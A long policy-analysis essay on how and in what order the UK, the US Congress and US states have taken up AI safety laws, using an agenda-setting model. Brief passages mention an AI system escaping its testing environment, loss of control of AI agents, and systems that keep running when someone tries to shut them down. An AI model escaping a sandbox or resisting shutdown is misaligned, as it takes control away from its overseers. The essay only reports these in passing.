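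Britain had no AI bill for Parliament to carry over or lose, so the main thing that survived was an institution, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It was to receive another £120 million in the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute has no statutory right to see a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, and the institute had only just resumed testing them. A British law could have made access a condition of selling in Britain, although it could not have overruled the US government.

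Part of the issue then moved into another bill. In September the government had refused to support a ban on superintelligence but was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On October 12, Narayan promised to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow.

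Commentators disagreed about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, found it too weak. He wrote that the clause lets the government gather information after somebody loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves reporting near misses voluntary. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. He also reported that the minister could not immediately give the Commons an example of what the clause would cover.

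Burnham has also revived the wider promise. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, he now wants major safeguards in place before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. He can draw on the institute's staff and evidence, but ministers would still need to write the bill, consult on it and decide which developers it covers. The government had expected to have done most of this by now.

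### Biden's executive order and its revocation

Even when a government adopts a rule, its successor can cancel it. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned AI tasks to dozens of agencies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under it and to suspend or rewrite any that conflicted with his own policy.

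| Part of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs and safety tests | Ended; the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but never finished it |
| Identity checks on foreign customers of cloud-computing companies | The Commerce Department proposed a rule but had not finished it when Biden left office |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House replaced them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and extra checks on high-impact uses |
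| Technical guidance on generative AI | Stayed available for companies to use voluntarily |
| Testing of frontier models by the AI Safety Institute | Continued on a voluntary basis under a new name |

The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to carry out work under the order, but the institute had its own staff and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and competition. By May 2026, the center was signing voluntary agreements with developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the National Law Review. This fits Peters and Hogwood's evidence that federal activity outlasts the public concern that prompted it.

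The National Law Review also reports that, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model, the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. This would be stricter than Biden's order, which had asked developers for information but had not required them to get permission. The administration had revoked that reporting duty as a burden on innovation less than a year and a half earlier, and now had to consider the new requirement without the regular reports that the unfinished Commerce rule would have provided.

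### How easily a new government can undo each kind of rule

An executive order needs no floor time, which makes it tempting when Congress is busy, but the next president can revoke it with a signature. Agencies can also be slow to carry it out. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered onerous, but the department still had not finished in May 2026.

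Agency rules last longer because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court before it can repeal one. But the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent rules by simple majorities if the president signs, including, for a new Congress, rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the old session. Congress used the act to pass the 22 laws of 2025 that only cancelled a rule. After a cancellation, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. An AI testing rule that an agency finishes just before a change of power could therefore leave its supporters worse off than if it had never been issued.

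A rider in an annual spending act normally expires with that year's money. If nobody wants to renegotiate it, Congress can keep renewing it for decades, as it has since 1976 with the ban on federal funding for most abortions. Riders in defence authorisation acts are often permanent, so the same AI provision could last a year or indefinitely, depending on which must-pass bill carries it.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The ban on assault weapons in Clinton's 1994 crime law had a ten-year sunset clause, and it expired in 2004 because Congress did not extend it, so opponents did not need the votes to repeal it. For AI, the case for a sunset clause is that tests written in 2027 may be useless by 2030, and a deadline forces Congress to review them. A sunset clause also means that delay helps the rule's opponents instead of its supporters. Supporters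 of a permanent law only have to block changes, but supporters of an expiring law need floor time, a majority and usually the president's signature to keep it. If nearly everyone would dislike a gap, as with the lapsed law on sharing cyberattack information, then by Romer and Rosenthal's logic whoever writes the renewal can ask for something extra.

Ordinary statutes are the hardest to undo, because a repeal has to get through the same process as a new law. They can still lose much of their effect without a repeal. A president can leave posts empty or put little effort into enforcement. Legislators can also postpone requirements before they take effect, as the EU and Colorado have done with parts of their AI laws.

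### Moderation as protection against repeal

In Example 5, Chen and Eraslan drop the assumption that settled issues stay settled. D governs in the first term and R in the second. Both are strong, and their ideal policies are again −1 and 1. The only two issues, D1 and D2, are both Democratic, with status quos of 2.5 and 2.

If R could not reopen D's law, D would move D1 all the way to −1 and R would then move D2 to 1. D would gain 3.5 in each term from its own law and 1 from R's, or 8 in total. Once R can reopen the law, D has to compare these plans:

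| D's law in the first term | R's choice in the second term | D's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves D1 from 2.5 to −1 | Reopens D1 and moves it to 1, gaining 2 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 |
| Moves D1 from 2.5 to 0 | Leaves D1 alone and moves D2 from 2 to 1, gaining 1 | 2 × 2.5 + 1 = 6 |
| Moves D2 from 2 to −0.5 | Leaves D2 alone and moves D1 from 2.5 to 1, gaining 1.5 | 2 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 6.5 |

R can act on only one issue during its term, so D's law survives if R would gain at least as much from acting on the other issue. R would gain exactly 1 from either issue in the second plan, and exactly 1.5 from either in the third. Chen and Eraslan assume that R leaves D's law alone when it is indifferent. Without that assumption, D would have to stop slightly short of 0 or −0.5, and it would have no single best policy because it could always move slightly closer.

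D gains 2.5 per term from its own law in both of the moderate plans. The third plan is better only because R then repairs the worse problem, which is worth 1.5 to D instead of 1. D therefore chooses the less pressing issue and a weaker rule on it, even though both governments are strong. In the basic model, manipulation is impossible when both governments are strong. Chen and Eraslan's conclusion that manipulation needs checks and balances thus depends on their assumption that nobody reopens a settled issue.

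The example suggests that a party writing an AI law should ask what its opponents will most want to change when they return to power. A moderate incident-reporting law may survive because the opponents would rather spend their time on something else, while a strict audit law might become their first target. The strict law would be safe if they could gain more than 2 on another issue.

The example fits a British government with a large majority fairly well, because such a government can repeal what it likes but has limited parliamentary time. It fits US federal statutes less well, because a new majority in Washington is often weak in the model's sense, and a weak R could not move D's law away from −1, since any change would hurt D. Executive orders don't meet the condition that time is limited. Every president has full power over them and can revoke one in almost no time. Trump's first-day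 order cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions at once, so he did not have to choose the ones he disliked most, and a milder AI order might have been cancelled too.

### What new governments change

Repeals in the United States tend to happen under the conditions that would make Example 5's threat believable. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were more common when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has many laws it never wanted and the votes to repeal them.

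Christopher Berry and William Howell found that Congress is more likely to alter or end a federal programme after a change of party control, particularly in the programme's first ten years, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The article, published after the Republicans won the House in 2010, suggested that programmes from Barack Obama's first two years were the most likely to end.

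Obama's health law was the obvious target for Republicans, who spent much of 2017 trying to replace it while they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In July, their last attempt of the summer fell one vote short in the Senate. That December, they used a tax law to reduce the penalty for going without insurance to zero. The episode supports Example 5's assumption that reopening a law uses up scarce time, but it also shows that an ambitious law can survive if enough people depend on it before its opponents return to power.

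Evidence from New Zealand also supports the point about time. Repealing a law is one of the largest single drafting jobs its parliament does, according to a count in The Spinoff's *Are we really the fastest repealers in the west?*. The typical law was 14 years old when parliament first repealed part of it. With three-year terms, that means it had lasted through at least four elections.

*Looking for the Party?* (Bevan and Greene, 2015) uses British acts of Parliament from 1945 to 2008 to study what new governments do with their time. It sorts the acts into 19 subjects and scores how much each subject's share stays the same from one year to the next, with 100 meaning that no share changed. If a parliament passes two health acts one year, then one on health and one on the environment the next, the score is 50.

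In Britain, new governments changed the mix of subjects more if they had a large majority or inherited a bad economy, and less if their party had many members. The mix became more stable the longer a party stayed in office. A later study of six countries by Bevan and Greene likewise found that a party's influence depends on the economy, its share of seats and the number of parties in the cabinet. The British result for new governments is fragile because the governing party changed only six times in the period after the 1945 election.

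Their measure also cannot test Example 5 directly. If one government passed an AI law and the next repealed it a year later, AI's share of the acts would stay the same, and the reversal would count as stability. A direct test would track individual laws and record how far each one was from what the next government wanted. The American studies come closer to this, and they suggest that an AI law passed in 2027 would be at risk mainly because it was new. If the presidency or Congress changes hands in January 2029, the law will be less than two years old, and some of its duties may not have taken effect.

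## In what order has the US Congress taken up AI safety?

Congress began studying the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, but the AI laws it has passed since mostly deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes, defence and investment in China. By December 4, 2026, it was close to passing limits on chip exports, but neither the full House nor the full Senate had voted on any of the main bills that would put safety duties on frontier developers.

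| Date | What came up | Action | Result by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | Nine closed Senate forums on AI | No vote | Recommendations in May 2024 |
| 2024 | Bills to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Committees in both chambers approved them | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| February–May 2025 | Take It Down Act | Senate passed it unanimously, House by 409–2 | Law since May 19, 2025 |
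| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill | House passed it, Senate removed it by 99–1 | Failed |
| November–December 2025 | Federal preemption in the defence bill for 2026 | Negotiators left it out | Failed; Trump signed an order on December 11 |
| December 2025 | Limits on investment in Chinese AI, and tests of AI in intelligence agencies | Passed as part of the defence act | Law since December 18, 2025 |
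| March 20, 2026 | White House framework for a national AI law | No vote | No law |
| June–July 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, then the FRONTIER Act | House leaders sent the bill to two committees | Trahan is rewriting it |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sponsors introduced it in both chambers | No vote |
| November–December 2026 | Energy permitting act | Senate passed it by 63–32, House on December 1 | Sent to the president |
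| December 2026 | Three chip-export bills in the defence bill for 2027 | Leaders and committee chairs agreed to include them | Final votes still to come |

### From the Senate forums to a law on deepfakes

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held the 2023 forums. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives attended the first one, along with union leaders and critics of the industry. Later sessions covered jobs, elections, liability, catastrophic risk and national security. The forums covered most of the competing issues, but the senators did not rank them in their May 2024 report. They asked the existing committees to write bills, with less than eight months of that Congress left and an election due before it ended.

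The next Congress started with an AI bill that almost nobody opposed. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim asks. The Federal Trade Commission, an existing agency, enforces the removal rule. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and the president signed it. The act does not require developers to change how they test or train models.

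### Federal preemption without a federal standard

Ted Cruz, the Republican who sponsored the deepfake bill, also led the effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A budget bill gave him an opportunity because, unlike most bills, it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Cruz over a compromise but then led the effort to remove the ban, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection had been "you can't preempt something with nothing".

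Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the provision out of the defence act too. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president cannot displace state law by himself, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*), so the order also told two White House officials to draft a national law for Congress. In their framework of March 20, 2026, the officials asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

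Blackburn published her own draft the same month. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and it included rules on children's online safety and audits for political bias, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Republicans now had two proposals that offered something in return for federal preemption, but neither had the Democratic votes it needed in the Senate.

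### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, an attempt at a standard both parties could accept. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Both the limit on states and the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

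Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. The draft also renewed the cyberattack information-sharing law until 2035, a provision that could have attracted members who cared little about frontier models.

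Two technology trade associations supported the draft, but safety groups, consumer groups and the AFL-CIO union federation objected to its limits on states. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

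The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, contained only one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Laws that protect children or govern companies that use AI would stay in force.

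The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the bill would both extend and limit the administration's power.

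The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action through September. That month, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members from both parties wrote to House leaders asking them to act on AI. In the letter, which Trahan's office released in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

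On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, which she calls "floor preemption". The outline also adds disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next models largely without people. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

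In eighteen months, the leading proposal for federal preemption shrank from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. Most of this change came before the election, but the Democratic victory helps explain the last step. If the parties fail to agree, state laws stay in force, which most Democrats can accept more easily than Obernolte can. Companies also have less reason to support a federal minimum, because each state could still add its own requirements under Trahan's outline. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

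### Chip exports in the post-election session

In late 2026, chip-export bills could be attached to a must-pass bill, the annual defence bill, but frontier safety bills had no must-pass bill to carry them. The House passed its defence bill for 2027 in July by 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had refused to begin debate on the Senate's version, citing military action involving Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Their refusal helped push the final negotiations past the election.

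Negotiators agreed to add three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or check where they are. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after talks with allied governments. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chair, gave the last approval the negotiators needed on December 3, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote on the final bill, and Trump had to sign it.

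The bills had become somewhat weaker by then. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing chip-making machines already in China, while the later one would require them to get permission. Lau and colleagues had described the November text of the AI OVERWATCH Act as a permanent ban. A change to an 18-month ban would matter for the next Congress, because a ban that starts in early 2027 could run out in the middle of the 2028 campaign.

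The House's defence bill also included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme stays in the final text, the Pentagon will have to track problems with its own AI systems, while frontier developers will still have no general federal duty to report theirs.

The defence negotiations took no floor time from other bills until the final vote. The energy permitting bill, by contrast, was before the Senate for ten days after senators voted to advance it, and they filed more than 170 amendments. Because senators could not agree on which amendments to vote on, they adopted only the sponsors' own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act had reached the floor, it would probably have attracted many amendments too, on state law, children and copyright.

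### What Democrats could take up in 2027

The incoming majority has many proposals, but Democrats disagree about whether to license developers, give them a federal charter like a bank's, or rely on standards and lawsuits.

| Option | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell's framework | Enforceable standards from the federal standards agency NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports | Trump opposes binding safety duties |
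| CLAIM Act | Let people sue a developer when its AI does something that would be illegal for a person | Needs Republican votes and Trump's signature |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Gives Trump's administration a new power that many Democrats may distrust |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists | Conflicts with Trump's aim of beating China in AI |
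| Oversight hearings | Make executives testify and hand over documents | Cannot create lasting legal duties |

Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her more power over hearings and markups than the sponsors of most rival plans. According to Crowell & Moring, her framework covers loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards, and dangerous cyber abilities. The ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research and keep running when somebody tries to shut it down. Existing models already help with AI research, so the bill's reach would depend on how courts and officials read the whole definition.

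Two days after the election, Schumer named another priority, which was to protect consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan is expected to advance bills on independent evaluation and liability, according to the same article. Neither Schumer nor Jeffries has published the order in which Congress would take up these bills.

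Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, assuming every member voted and all Democrats voted to override. A budget bill avoids the filibuster but not the veto, and it cannot include safety rules that have little to do with the budget. Democrats could use one to tax AI companies, but probably not to require audits.

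A must-pass bill is therefore the more realistic route for safety rules, although Trump might change his mind about a separate law. Sanders says Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). The Trump administration has already considered requiring government clearance for some frontier models, so a narrow law on cyber or biological risks has a better chance than a general duty of care.

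Hearings don't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature, and the National Law Review predicts that they will come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they can follow up with subpoenas. Oversight could therefore give Congress some of the information that an incident-reporting law would, without taking up floor time. But companies could dispute each request, and the reports might stop when control of the House next changed.

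### Where AI issues fall on the model's scale

Applying Chen and Eraslan's model means judging what each party wants and how far the status quo is from it. On rules for frontier developers, the scale can run from strict on the left to lax on the right, with the Democrats' ideal at −1 and the Republicans' at 1. If the absence of a federal rule counts as 1.5, both parties want something stricter. A weak Democratic government could then move policy to 0.5 without making Republicans worse off. There is some evidence that Republicans do want stricter rules, since the FRONTIER Act has Republican sponsors and 53 per cent of Republicans in a survey Hendrix cites said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

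But Congress may not be starting from 1.5. Frontier developers must already follow the California law, and a large company may well use one safety plan for the whole country. If state rules have in practice moved policy to 0.8, any stricter federal rule would leave Republicans worse off, and the issue would be controversial in the model's sense. It would also be controversial if Trump's ideal is no mandatory rule. In 2027, Democrats may therefore be able to bargain over the issue with Obernolte but not with the president, whose signature they need.

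Federal preemption is easier to place in the model because the status quo lies between the two sides' ideals. Most Democrats want states to keep or strengthen their AI laws, while the White House wants to displace many of them. The model correctly predicts that a weak Republican government would not get preemption through the 2025 defence bill. It does less well on the budget bill, where Republicans were strong because they needed only their own votes. In the model, a strong party can choose any policy, but Republicans could not agree among themselves. Cox and McCubbins' account of a divided majority explains that failure better.

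The June draft tried to get around the controversy by trading federal safety rules for limits on state law. In the model, such a trade can leave Democrats no better off than a separate bill on the frontier rule would. Suppose that existing state laws are at 0 on the same kind of scale. With a separate bill, Democrats could move the frontier rule from 1.5 to 0.5 and gain 1. With a trade, they could move it to 0 and compensate Republicans by moving state law to 0.5. Democrats would then gain 1.5 on the first issue and lose 0.5 on the second, for a net gain of 1.

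Trading helps only if the parties care about the two issues to different degrees. If Republicans cared twice as much about state law as about the frontier rule, moving state law to 0.25 would be enough to compensate them, and Democrats would gain 1.25. The numbers are invented, but the example may explain why the June draft did poorly, since many Democrats cared at least as much about keeping state laws as Republicans did about displacing them.

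Members of both parties considered the existing rules on chip exports too lax. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed all three bills, and the Republicans Jim Banks and Brian Mast had also pressed for tighter rules. Trump had let Nvidia sell China the less advanced H200 chip, but he supported keeping Blackwell chips out. He therefore disagreed with Congress much less about chips than about mandatory safety rules for developers.

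### Which of the four manipulations fits?

The post-election session looks most like preemptive agenda-setting, because Republicans were about to lose control of Congress and passed or prepared laws on subjects Democrats had promised to take up. The September version of the permitting bill would have required energy regulators to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, which Schumer had named a priority for the new Congress. The chip bills would partly settle another issue before Warren and her colleagues took over the committees.

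However, Republicans had other reasons to pass both bills. The permitting bill mainly speeds up environmental reviews, Trump strongly supported it, and its sponsors had negotiated throughout the Congress. Senator Banks had been trying to restrict chip sales since 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. That early start does not rule out preemption, because in the model a party may preempt even when its risk of losing power is small. But preempting means giving up something the party would rather do first, and there is no sign that Republicans gave up another achievable AI law to pass the chip restrictions.

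Steering does not fit the post-election session well. Republicans left federal preemption, which many of them wanted most, for the next Congress, but they had already tried twice to pass it. Steering would also require Democrats to settle preemption in a way that Republicans like, and Trahan's outline does the opposite. Waiting for the moment does not apply either, because Republicans were about to lose strength.

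Congress came closest to seizing the moment in the summer of 2025. Republicans could pass budget measures without Democratic votes, a power they might have lost in the midterms, and they tried to use it on an issue that Democrats would never let them settle later. This attempt at a strategic order failed, but it resembles the case in Chen and Eraslan's footnote in which a strong party with a short list of issues takes a controversial one first.

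Under the model, the new Congress would either engage in preemptive agenda-setting or wait. Trahan's bill would be an example of the first, but Trump would have to accept a minimum standard that leaves California's stricter rules in place, and so far even Obernolte has not agreed.

If Democrats waited, they would start with something Republicans want badly and leave their own most important AI issue until 2029, when they hope to be stronger. They could start with children's safety. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act had 75 co-sponsors from both parties in early 2026, and Josh Hawley, another Republican, had a bipartisan bill to ban AI companions for children. Democrats could pass a children's safety bill that protects state laws, then return to developer liability after the presidential election. This would be a large gamble, because they would be strong in the model's sense only if they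 held the presidency and gained four more Senate seats, or if they abolished the filibuster.

Democrats will be too weak in 2027 to seize the moment. Steering would require them to leave frontier safety to a future Republican government and hope it takes up the issue. After 2025 and 2026, few Democrats are likely to count on that.

### Simpler explanations for the order

Ease of agreement explains much of the record. The deepfake law passed almost unanimously, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Federal preemption and broad safety duties faced much more opposition. But wide support did not get the Kids Online Safety Act passed, even though it had more co-sponsors than it needed to overcome a filibuster. Tech Policy Press reports that in the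 House, the parties disagreed over whether such bills should displace stronger state laws. Dozens of bipartisan bills were still waiting in September 2026, further evidence that widely supported measures can wait a long time for a vote.

Must-pass bills help explain which of the agreed measures advanced. The defence act of December 2025 included the limits on investment in Chinese technology, which extended existing rules on AI and chips to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But negotiators kept federal preemption out of the act. They also dropped the GAIN AI Act, Banks's earlier proposal to give US buyers priority for advanced chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

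Recent incidents explain less about the order than their prominence suggests. In November 2026, Nvidia was in a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues say that his return to the company added momentum to the chip bills. But *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already working in July to put the same three bills into the defence bill. The scandal therefore did not put chips on the agenda, though it may have weakened Nvidia's lobbying enough for the bills to survive this time.

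The July breach at Hugging Face did not move frontier safety ahead of chips, which suggests that incidents do not decide the order in which Congress takes up issues. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment that week as the kind of incident the public should know about. But the bill's main ideas had already appeared in the June draft, and it had not received a committee vote by the end of September.

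The best explanation for this order is that a measure needed the support of most members, a place in a must-pass bill (one that leaders were going to pass anyway), and a president who was not firmly against it. The investment limits met these conditions in 2025, and the chip measure did in 2026. The deepfake law did not need a must-pass bill because nobody in the Senate objected to it. Strategy over future terms explains little else, except the Republicans' attempt to use the budget bill in 2025.

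### How to tell a strategic order from an easy one

Congress could start with the same law whether it is passing the easiest bills first or ordering them strategically. If Democrats pass a children's safety bill in 2027, they may be saving a liability bill for 2029, or they may have the votes for only the first. To test this fairly, researchers would need to estimate each bill's support and its importance to each party before the new Congress begins. They could use co-sponsor lists, public commitments and interviews with staff, then compare the estimates with the order of committee and floor votes.

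The strongest sign of strategy would be if Schumer had 60 votes and a probable signature for a liability law that his party badly wanted, but used the time for a less valuable bill. Ease of agreement could not explain that choice, though a dispute between committees or a deal on another subject might, and those would have to be ruled out. Private messages or memoirs could help if they showed leaders weighing what the next government would do.

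Changes in the election forecast would provide another test. Suppose the polls turned against the Democrats in 2028 while support in Congress for the AI bills stayed the same. If Democratic leaders then rushed to settle the future of state AI laws, which a Republican government would want to decide itself, that would be evidence of preemptive agenda-setting. If they had been holding back their own main issue until they had more power, worse polls should make them bring it forward. If they ordered the bills only by how easy they were to pass, the order would not change.

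## In what order have US states and other governments taken up AI safety?

The European Union put general safety duties on frontier developers before California, New York and Illinois did, and Congress has yet to do so. These laws are evidence of which duties governments adopt first. But a legislature's first law on an issue is often what remains of a more ambitious bill, so it can be a poor guide to what legislators wanted most.

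### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener tried to settle most of the competing issues with one bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

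Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Wiener, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured public disclosure of companies' safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation.

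Wiener tailored his next bill, SB 53, to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and the California Governor's Office (2025) said it built on the researchers' recommendations. SB 53 kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from the earlier bill, but limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down, the ban on dangerous releases, the checks on computing customers and the lawsuits over harm.

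Audit requirements lasted a little longer before being dropped. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without required audits, California relies mainly on companies to describe their own precautions. The state can fine a developer that breaks its published safety plan, but it has less power over one that writes a weak plan and follows it.

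Chen and Eraslan's model does not explain this order well. California Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both chambers and can expect to keep them, so they are strong in both terms. The model predicts that they will start with the issue that benefits them most. They tried something like this in 2024, and a governor from their own party stopped them. Cox and McCubbins' point about divided majorities fits better, although here the division was between the legislature and the governor. Lack of time was probably a smaller obstacle than in Congress. In 2026, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*.

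### Rules for auditors before audits

California returned to audits in 2026 with SB 813. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025, it dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later he replaced the whole text with a plan for AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions, which show how much a proposal's subject can change before it passes.

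The first AI version of SB 813 was mainly about liability. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That spring McNerney weakened the protection so that courts would only have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025.

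McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption and with a new state commission to choose the organisations. By the end of August, the bill gave that job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, instead. The Assembly then passed it by 67 votes to 6, the Senate agreed without opposition, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

The final law lets the agency designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but does not require any company to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit but does not have to accept it as proof that the developer took care. A companion law, AB 1405, covers the wider group of firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California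 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

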